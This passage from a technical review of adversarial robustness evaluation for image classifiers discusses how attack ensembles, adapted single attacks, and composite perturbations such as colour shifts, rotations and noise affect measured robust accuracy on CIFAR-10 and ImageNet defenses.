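Yao and colleagues report no scores for the individual attacks in their ensembles, so the exact gain from composition is unknown for all 24 defenses. Some of their other experiments suggest that adapting a single attack often matters more than combining attacks.

They say most of the ten-point gain on JEM with the extra layers came from removing the reverse sigmoid, which would also help a single gradient attack. They also ran the same 50-step APGD-CE attack with three different BPDA substitutes on thermometer encoding, a defense whose first step is non-differentiable. Robust accuracy was 18.5% when the substitute returned its input unchanged, 8.9% with a single convolution layer and 3.7% with a small two-layer network. The choice of substitute alone changed robust accuracy by almost 15 points.

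Tuning also helped without any pooling. On the nine defenses tested at 4/255, Yao and colleagues compared the best of four single attacks at the default settings of standard software libraries with the best single attack after a search over settings. The tuned attack left robust accuracy 5.5 points lower on average, and typically used larger steps and more of them.

The second-largest gain over AutoAttack in the paper comes from a single attack, so composition contributed nothing to it. On k-WTA with adversarial training at 4/255, AutoAttack left 64.91% robust accuracy, and the usual search for three attacks found an ensemble that left 63.56%. When Yao and colleagues raised the time limit from one second to 30, the search selected NES alone, which left 17.70%. At each step, NES measures the model's scores on hundreds or thousands of randomly altered copies of the image, which probably averages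 out the jumps that ruin an exact gradient. The NES run took 38 hours and AutoAttack took 2.6, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

NES is also the strongest reported attack on k-WTA with adversarial training at 8/255, where earlier researchers used it to reduce robust accuracy to 0.16%. Yao and colleagues left NES out of their pool for this defense to test whether their search could find a replacement. The search found an ensemble of three versions of Square, which reduced robust accuracy to 2.31%. NES alone therefore did better than both that ensemble and AutoAttack, which reduced it to 5.40%.

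Some members of the searched ensembles were probably redundant. If no candidate breaks any remaining image, the search still has to add one, and the choice is nearly arbitrary. On AWP with random rotation, the ensemble is PGD followed by two versions of the one-step attack FGSM, so PGD may account for most of the 7.54-point gain.

Composition seems to have helped most on the confidence-calibrated defense, where an attack must cause an error that the detector also accepts. The searched ensemble left 39.54% accuracy with three attacks and 26.87% with eight, though the larger version took almost twice as long to run. In the original paper on this defense, a single adapted attack left 36.9%, and pooling it with black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs, lowered this to 31.6%. If the adapted attack was the strongest in that pool, composition gained 5.3 points, far more than on any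 well-defended model. Neither comparison gave a single attack the same budget as the ensemble.

Even on weak defenses, an ensemble may not gain much over the member that suits the model, as Croce and Hein found with AutoAttack. But an evaluator who uses the ensemble does not have to guess which member that is.

### When no attack in the pool fits

That advantage disappears if every attack in the pool fails for the same reason. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defense that gives the classifier four copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. Extra classifiers use the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. CrossMax first shifts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class.

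Without adversarial training, the strongest version reached a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best model on the leaderboard. The tests used 128 and 512 images and AutoAttack's version for randomised defenses, which runs two APGD attacks with EOT and leaves out Square, so both attacks depended on the model's gradients.

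CrossMax makes those gradients unreliable. The layer that supplies the third-highest score can change as the attack alters the image, so a step against one layer may soon be useless. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* by attacking a copy of the model that averages the layers' scores instead, then testing the altered images on the real defense. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 on 100 images, averaged over ten runs.

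| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + gradients from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + a different loss and stronger settings | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Separately adapted APGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Best of the adapted PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Adapted PGD lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 50.5 points more than AutoAttack did. Combining it with adapted APGD lowered accuracy by another 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100. Results vary by about two points between runs, so the gains from combining the attacks are too small to estimate precisely, but adaptation clearly accounts for almost the whole drop.

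Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the publicly released code. They could not test the strongest versions from the original paper because neither those models nor their training code was public.

An earlier version of the evaluation, by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, reported robust accuracy near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the attack in that version broke the threat model. It chained up to 20 stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. The largest change was about 30/255 after four stages and could reach 160/255. The corrected attack saves its altered images, and a separate program checks them against the original defense.

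Fort also ran his own attack within the proper budget on a stronger version of the defense, and reported a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the 13.6%, since the models differ and a better attack might lower Fort's figure. He argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, he showed the audience two altered images and a short list of classes, and they mostly chose the same wrong labels as the model.

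Randomised defenses also make robust accuracy harder to measure. On CIFAR-100, Fort and Lakshminarayanan list an overall robust accuracy of 48.16%, but only 40.63% and 37.32% for the two APGD attacks. If each image is either broken or not, the overall figure cannot be higher than either of these, because the ensemble breaks every image that any of its attacks breaks. The attacks probably counted an image as broken after one wrong answer, and the model then classified some of these images correctly under new random noise. More attacks give the model more chances to misclassify an image because of the noise, so a fair test has to classify the final images again, preferably several times.

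### Signs that the defense is weak

When adding an attack produces a large gain, the usual reason is that the earlier attacks were failing. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of spoiled gradients:

- a one-step attack beats attacks that take many steps;
- a black-box attack beats attacks with full access to the model;
- an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss;
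- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

A black-box attack has less information than a white-box one, so it should not outperform it if the gradients are useful. On the Madry model, the black-box attack Square was the weakest of AutoAttack's four members by more than eight points. On the k-WTA models, Square and NES, another black-box attack, succeeded on many images where gradient attacks had failed. At default settings, FGSM also beat PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on k-WTA with adversarial training at 4/255, so this defense showed two of the signs of hidden gradients.

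A faulty attack can also make a later addition look better than it is. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last image of a run even if an earlier one had fooled the model. A second attack could then get credit for errors that PGD had already found and discarded. Pintor and colleagues propose automatic checks for this and five other failures. One flags a run whose loss is still improving noticeably in its last ten steps, which suggests that the attack needs more steps or a larger step size before anyone adds another attack.

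A defense can hide its gradients without showing any of the five warning signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined one such defense, which adds learned amounts of noise inside the network. On 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255, one version of it raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under PGD from 50.94% to 60.38%. Adding EOT to PGD reduced that accuracy to 42.62%, below the 50.94% the model had without the noise.

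A more direct check is to test the attack on a model with known errors. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer of the *Ensemble everything everywhere* model so that every image had an adversarial example within the allowed perturbation, then ran the original evaluation's attack on the retrained model. A reliable attack would have succeeded on every image, but this one succeeded on only 60%.

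## Combining different kinds of perturbation

Composite perturbations make much larger gains than ensembles or sequences, even on adversarially trained models without gradient masking. Combining colour shifts, a small rotation and pixel noise can cut a model's robust accuracy from about 50% to below 4%. But the attacker in these experiments can usually apply every kind of change at full strength, so the composite may alter the image more than any single component could. In a fairer test, where all the changes share one budget, the gains are smaller but still far above the tenths of a percentage point typical within one threat model.

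### Choosing one kind of change or mixing several

Suppose an attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees or add noise of up to 4/255. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two versions of this attacker. The first uses only one kind of change on each image, whichever works better. It chooses from the union of the two sets of allowed changes, S₁ ∪ S₂, and an ensemble with one attack per kind approximates it.

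The second attacker may mix the two kinds under a shared budget. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine adversary. It combines

a change from β · S₁ with a change from (1 − β) · S₂, for any β from 0 to 1

where β · S₁ is the set S₁ scaled down by the factor β. With β = 0.5, the attacker could rotate by up to 15 degrees and add noise of up to 2/255. Setting β to 0 or 1 gives back the single kinds, so true robust accuracy against this attacker can only be equal or lower than against the first.

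A third attacker applies all the changes one after another, each at full strength. *Position* (2024), a paper on defending against several attacks at once, calls robustness to this attacker "compositional." It argues that the union and the full composition may be more realistic for security than an average over attacks, because a real attacker would keep using whatever works.

### What mixing can gain under a shared budget

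For a linear classifier, mixing two kinds of pixel noise gains nothing. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b and decides by its sign. A mixed change r = β·r₁ + (1 − β)·r₂ shifts the score by

β · (w·r₁) + (1 − β) · (w·r₂)

When an attack on a linear classifier splits its budget between two kinds of perturbation, it shifts the classifier's output by a weighted average of the shifts each kind would cause with the full budget, so the combined shift cannot exceed the larger of the two. Tramèr and Boneh prove that this attacker therefore causes the same error rate, on any data, as one who uses only the stronger kind for each input. The argument also applies to classifiers that are linear within the budget around each image.

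Rotations and translations are different, because a small one may do as much damage as a large one. Tramèr and Boneh model them as moving one informative feature of the image to any of N positions, and prove that mixing them with ℓ∞ noise is then strictly stronger than the union, even against a linear classifier. In their proof, they construct an image with a score of 1.1, in units where the full noise budget lowers the score by 1. Noise alone leaves 0.1, so the classifier is still right. Moving the feature to the best position also leaves 0.1, but uses only 2/N of the spatial budget. With N = 49, which corresponds to translations of up to three pixels in each direction, the attacker still has 47/49 of the noise budget. Using both lowers the score to 1.1 − 1 − 0.96 = −0.86, and the classifier is wrong.

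Mixing two kinds of noise can also strengthen an attack if the classifier is not linear. Tramèr and Boneh construct a two-class problem on which one classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy against an attacker who uses either ℓ∞ or ℓ1 noise, where ℓ1 limits the sum of all changes. When the attacker mixes the two, no classifier can exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing. The mixture works because one third of the ℓ1 budget is enough to erase the most informative feature, and two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget is enough to erase the class information in all the others.

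### The measured gains

Tramèr and Boneh tested the mixtures on models adversarially trained against both kinds of change. For each training image, they used whichever attack's output was more damaging. The noise budget was 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spatial changes could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

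| Kinds of change | Stronger one alone | Better one for each image | Mixture, shared budget | Gain from mixing in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ∞ and spatial | 85.6% | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 65.7% to 72.4% | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 62.5% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

The mixtures gained 23.0 points, 9.7 to 16.4 points, and 4.5 points over the stronger kind of perturbation alone. The gain in the second row is a range because it comes from the average of the two separate scores (72.4%) and the score for the union.

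Weak baselines are unlikely to explain the two larger gains, because the spatial attack tried every rotation and translation on a grid, and the noise attack had 20 restarts on CIFAR-10 and 40 on digits. The mixed attack drew random rotations and translations from the scaled-down range, ran a noise attack on each with the remaining budget, and kept the result that was worst for the model. The models' training included no mixed images, which is a better explanation for part of the gain.

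Tramèr and Boneh interpret the 3.1-point gap for the two kinds of noise as consistent with their linear result, that the mixture is no stronger than the union. That interpretation seems too strong. If both attacks ran on the same 1,000 images, they would have to disagree on at least about 240 for the 31-image gap to fall within two standard errors. The mixture probably did break more images, though perhaps only because it searched more.

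Letting an attacker choose between different kinds of perturbation for each input, without combining them, gains little when one kind is much stronger. A CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ∞ noise had 71.0% robust accuracy under that noise, about 9.0% under spatial changes, and 8.7% when the attacker could use either. When ℓ1 noise replaced the spatial changes, robust accuracy was 16.4% both under ℓ1 alone and when the attacker could use either ℓ1 or ℓ∞.

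### Six kinds of change at full strength

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, let the attacker apply up to six changes in sequence. They also call their method CAA, but it is unrelated to Mao and colleagues' search. Five of the changes are semantic, meaning that they alter the image visibly without changing what it shows. The limits on CIFAR-10 are:

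- hue: any rotation of the colour wheel;
- saturation and contrast: multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3;
- brightness: up to 0.2 added or subtracted, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- rotation: up to 10 degrees either way;
- ℓ∞ noise: up to 8/255.

Each semantic change has a single setting δ, such as the angle of rotation. The attack starts from a random value and improves it with

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∂L/∂δ) )

where α is the step size and clipping keeps δ within its limits. This is PGD on one number instead of thousands of colour values. The attack takes ten steps for the first change, passes the altered image to the second, and so on.

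Hsiung and colleagues learn the order using a table of weights with one row for each position in the sequence and one column for each kind of change. Every row and column sums to 1. At each position, the method blends the results of all the changes according to their weights. The gradient of the loss on the blended image then shows which weights to raise. After rescaling the rows and columns, the method assigns each change to one position and attacks again in the new order. It tries up to five orders and stops as soon as the model makes an error.

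The next table gives the robust accuracy of six models adversarially trained under ℓ∞ against each perturbation alone. The ImageNet noise budget is 4/255. FAT and Fast-AT are further variants of adversarial training.

| Model | No attack | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Brightness | Contrast | Noise, PGD | Noise, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.0% | 70.8% | 84.8% | 79.5% | 77.0% | 79.9% | 53.5% | 49.2% |
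| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.9% | 65.7% | 82.7% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 55.8% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10, FAT | 88.1% | 69.0% | 85.4% | 77.0% | 73.1% | 76.5% | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 85.4% | 67.5% | 83.0% | 77.0% | 68.3% | 70.8% | 59.4% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 62.4% | 38.1% | 58.4% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 33.5% | 28.9% |
| ImageNet, Fast-AT | 53.8% | 27.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 44.0% | 27.5% | 24.7% |

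Hue is the strongest semantic change on all six models, and noise is the strongest change overall. The combinations, applied in the learned order, leave much less:

| Model | Five semantic changes | Gain over hue | All six changes | Gain over PGD noise | Gain over AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 21.3% | 49.5 | 3.7% | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 8.1% | 57.6 | 1.5% | 54.3 | 51.0 |
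| CIFAR-10, FAT | 9.8% | 59.2 | 1.5% | 53.2 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, AWP | 7.9% | 59.6 | 1.7% | 57.7 | 54.5 |
| ImageNet, standard | 9.0% | 29.1 | 2.8% | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| ImageNet, Fast-AT | 3.6% | 24.2 | 1.0% | 26.5 | 23.7 |

Hsiung and colleagues do not report an ensemble of the single attacks, but the single-attack scores put an upper bound on how many images one could break. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, the five semantic attacks break 16.2%, 2.2%, 7.5%, 10.0% and 7.1% of all images. Even if no two of them broke the same image, an ensemble would break only 43.0% and leave 44.0% correctly classified. The composite attack leaves 21.3%, so at least 22.7 points of its gain come from applying several changes to the same image. The same calculation gives at least 17 points on the other three CIFAR-10 models. On ImageNet, the single attacks break too many images for the bound to be useful.

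The calculation assumes that each single attack found nearly all the errors it could cause. Ten gradient steps may miss some, and the composite attack makes many more attempts. Since each semantic change has only one adjustable parameter, an evaluator could check this with little compute by trying a fine grid of values.

### How much the order matters

Using the learned order instead of a random one lowered robust accuracy by a further 2.7 to 10.2 points with the five semantic changes, and by 2.1 to 7.1 points with all six. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the six-change test on CIFAR-10 ten times, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Still, most of the gain from combining changes does not depend on their order. On the standard CIFAR-10 model, all six changes in random order reduced robust accuracy to 10.8%, which is 42.7 points lower than with PGD noise alone. It is also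 unclear whether the random version could try as many orders as the learned one, so extra attempts may explain part of the difference between them.

Hsiung and colleagues combined noise with each semantic change in both orders on ImageNet and measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the model misclassify. On the standard model, this rate was 3.3 to 9.4 percentage points higher when the semantic change came first. One reason is that noise added last is tuned to the final image, whereas changing the contrast or angle afterward can make the noise less effective.

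An attack with a larger threat model can still be weaker. On the same ImageNet model, AutoAttack broke 53.6% of the correctly classified images with noise alone. Five of the ten ordered pairs broke only 48.8% to 52.5%, although they could add the same amount of noise and also alter the image in a second way. Their noise came from a short run of PGD, a weaker search than AutoAttack.

The search method also matters when an attack combines all six changes. When Hsiung and colleagues adjusted all the settings at once instead of one change at a time, the success rate on the standard CIFAR-10 model fell from 95.8% to 72.0%. The limits on each change were the same in both searches.

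### Models trained for other changes

Much of the gap reflects what the models were trained to resist. Under the five semantic changes, a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 without adversarial training kept 44.2% accuracy, compared with 21.3% for the adversarially trained one. Training against ℓ∞ noise had apparently made the model more vulnerable to these changes. *TaFD* (2026) describes the two kinds of robustness as conflicting, because one requires resistance to fine local noise and the other requires stability under large changes to the whole image.

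Tramèr and Boneh prove that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple two-class problem. A classifier can resist small noise by relying on a single strong feature, but a translation can hide that feature. It can instead resist translations by relying on many weak features, but small noise can erase those. With N = 49, either approach gives less than 10% error against the attack it resists, but any single classifier averages at least about 42.5% error over the two attacks.

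Hsiung and colleagues also trained models on composite perturbations. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-50 trained with the learned order had 66.6% robust accuracy under the five semantic changes together, compared with 78.0% under rotation alone, now the strongest of the five. The gain from combining them was therefore 11.4 points, down from 49.5 on the model trained only against noise. With all six changes, robust accuracy was 21.8%, compared with 46.6% under PGD noise alone, still a gain of 24.8 points. The composite training reduced robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.2% to 41.9%.

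These results resemble those for ensembles under different distances, where the gains also shrank on models trained for the distance being tested. But here a substantial gain remains after training, partly because the composite attacker can still use six full perturbation budgets.

Hsiung and colleagues argue that a ranking based only on ℓ∞ noise gives an incomplete picture of robustness. For the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the rank correlation between AutoAttack and their composite attack was only 0.36 with random order and 0.38 with learned order, where 1 would mean identical rankings. However, the correlation between the two versions of the composite attack was even lower, at 0.16. Ten models with similar scores may be too few for a stable ranking.

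### Fog followed by noise

Mao and colleagues also ran their search for attack sequences without an overall limit on how much the image could change. They used Bird&Bicycle, a contest in which a classifier must tell birds from bicycles and the attacker may alter an image in any way that leaves its content clear to people. The search drew on the contest's 19 practice attacks: 17 common corruptions such as fog and blur, a spatial attack, and noise from SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs. Each attack kept its strength from the contest, so the search varied only which attacks were used and in what order.

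The contest's top two defenses had nearly 100% robust accuracy against every attack used alone. Applying fog twice and then SPSA noise of up to 16/255 reduced both to around zero on the 250 test images. The combination therefore outperformed its strongest component by nearly 100 percentage points.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the defenses had overfitted to the individual attacks. Their result shows that a defense can resist fog and noise separately and still fail on foggy images with noise, but not how much the combination itself contributed. Two layers of fog are more than the fog attack could add alone, and SPSA is a fairly weak way to search for noise. The paper lacks two controls that would help, a stronger noise attack on the clear images and the fog attack alone at a higher strength. It shows sample images to demonstrate that their content is still clear, but does not report the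 test with human judges that the contest's rules would require.

Mao and colleagues' introduction gives an example with only two attacks, a spatial one and FGSM, the single-step noise attack. Running FGSM on the output of the spatial attack gave a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the two. This isolates the effect of mixing attacks better than the contest result does, because the ensemble contains the same two attacks, but the sequence still has two full budgets per image. Mao and colleagues do not name the model or the data, or say whether 26% means percentage points or a relative increase.

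### A fair comparison

One way to make the comparison fair is to measure each change as a fraction of its own limit and require the fractions to add up to no more than 1. If the rotation limit is 10 degrees, a rotation of 5 degrees then leaves room for noise of up to 4/255, half the noise limit. On this scale, Hsiung and colleagues' full attack can reach a total of 6, and the sequence of fog, fog and noise has a total of 3. The strongest component can still use its whole range under the shared limit, so the composite can outperform it only if a mixture of changes does more damage than one kind of change at its full limit.

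Tramèr and Boneh ran this comparison for two kinds of change at a time and found gains of 3.1 to 21.2 points over the union. Hsiung et al. and Mao et al. reported much larger gains but did not run the comparison for their combinations, so it is unknown how much of those gains would remain over the union. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still lists combining kinds of change to make stronger attacks as a topic for future research.

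Even a shared budget depends on how the evaluator sets the limits. Tramèr and Boneh treat a 30-degree rotation as equal to noise of 4/255, and a different equivalence could change the result. Hsiung and colleagues set very uneven limits. Their brightness limit of 0.2 lets colour values shift by up to 51 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, over six times the noise budget, and their hue limit allows every possible colour rotation. An evaluator could instead ask people how different the altered images look, and set the limits so that the largest change of each kind is about equally visible.

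Applying the shared limit to all six changes would also require searching for the best way to divide it among them. An even split would allow a rotation of only 1.7 degrees, noise of 1.3/255 and a brightness shift of 8.5 steps, and this combination could easily be weaker than noise alone. The attack would have to choose the division separately for each image, and the noise attack it is compared with should get the same number of queries.
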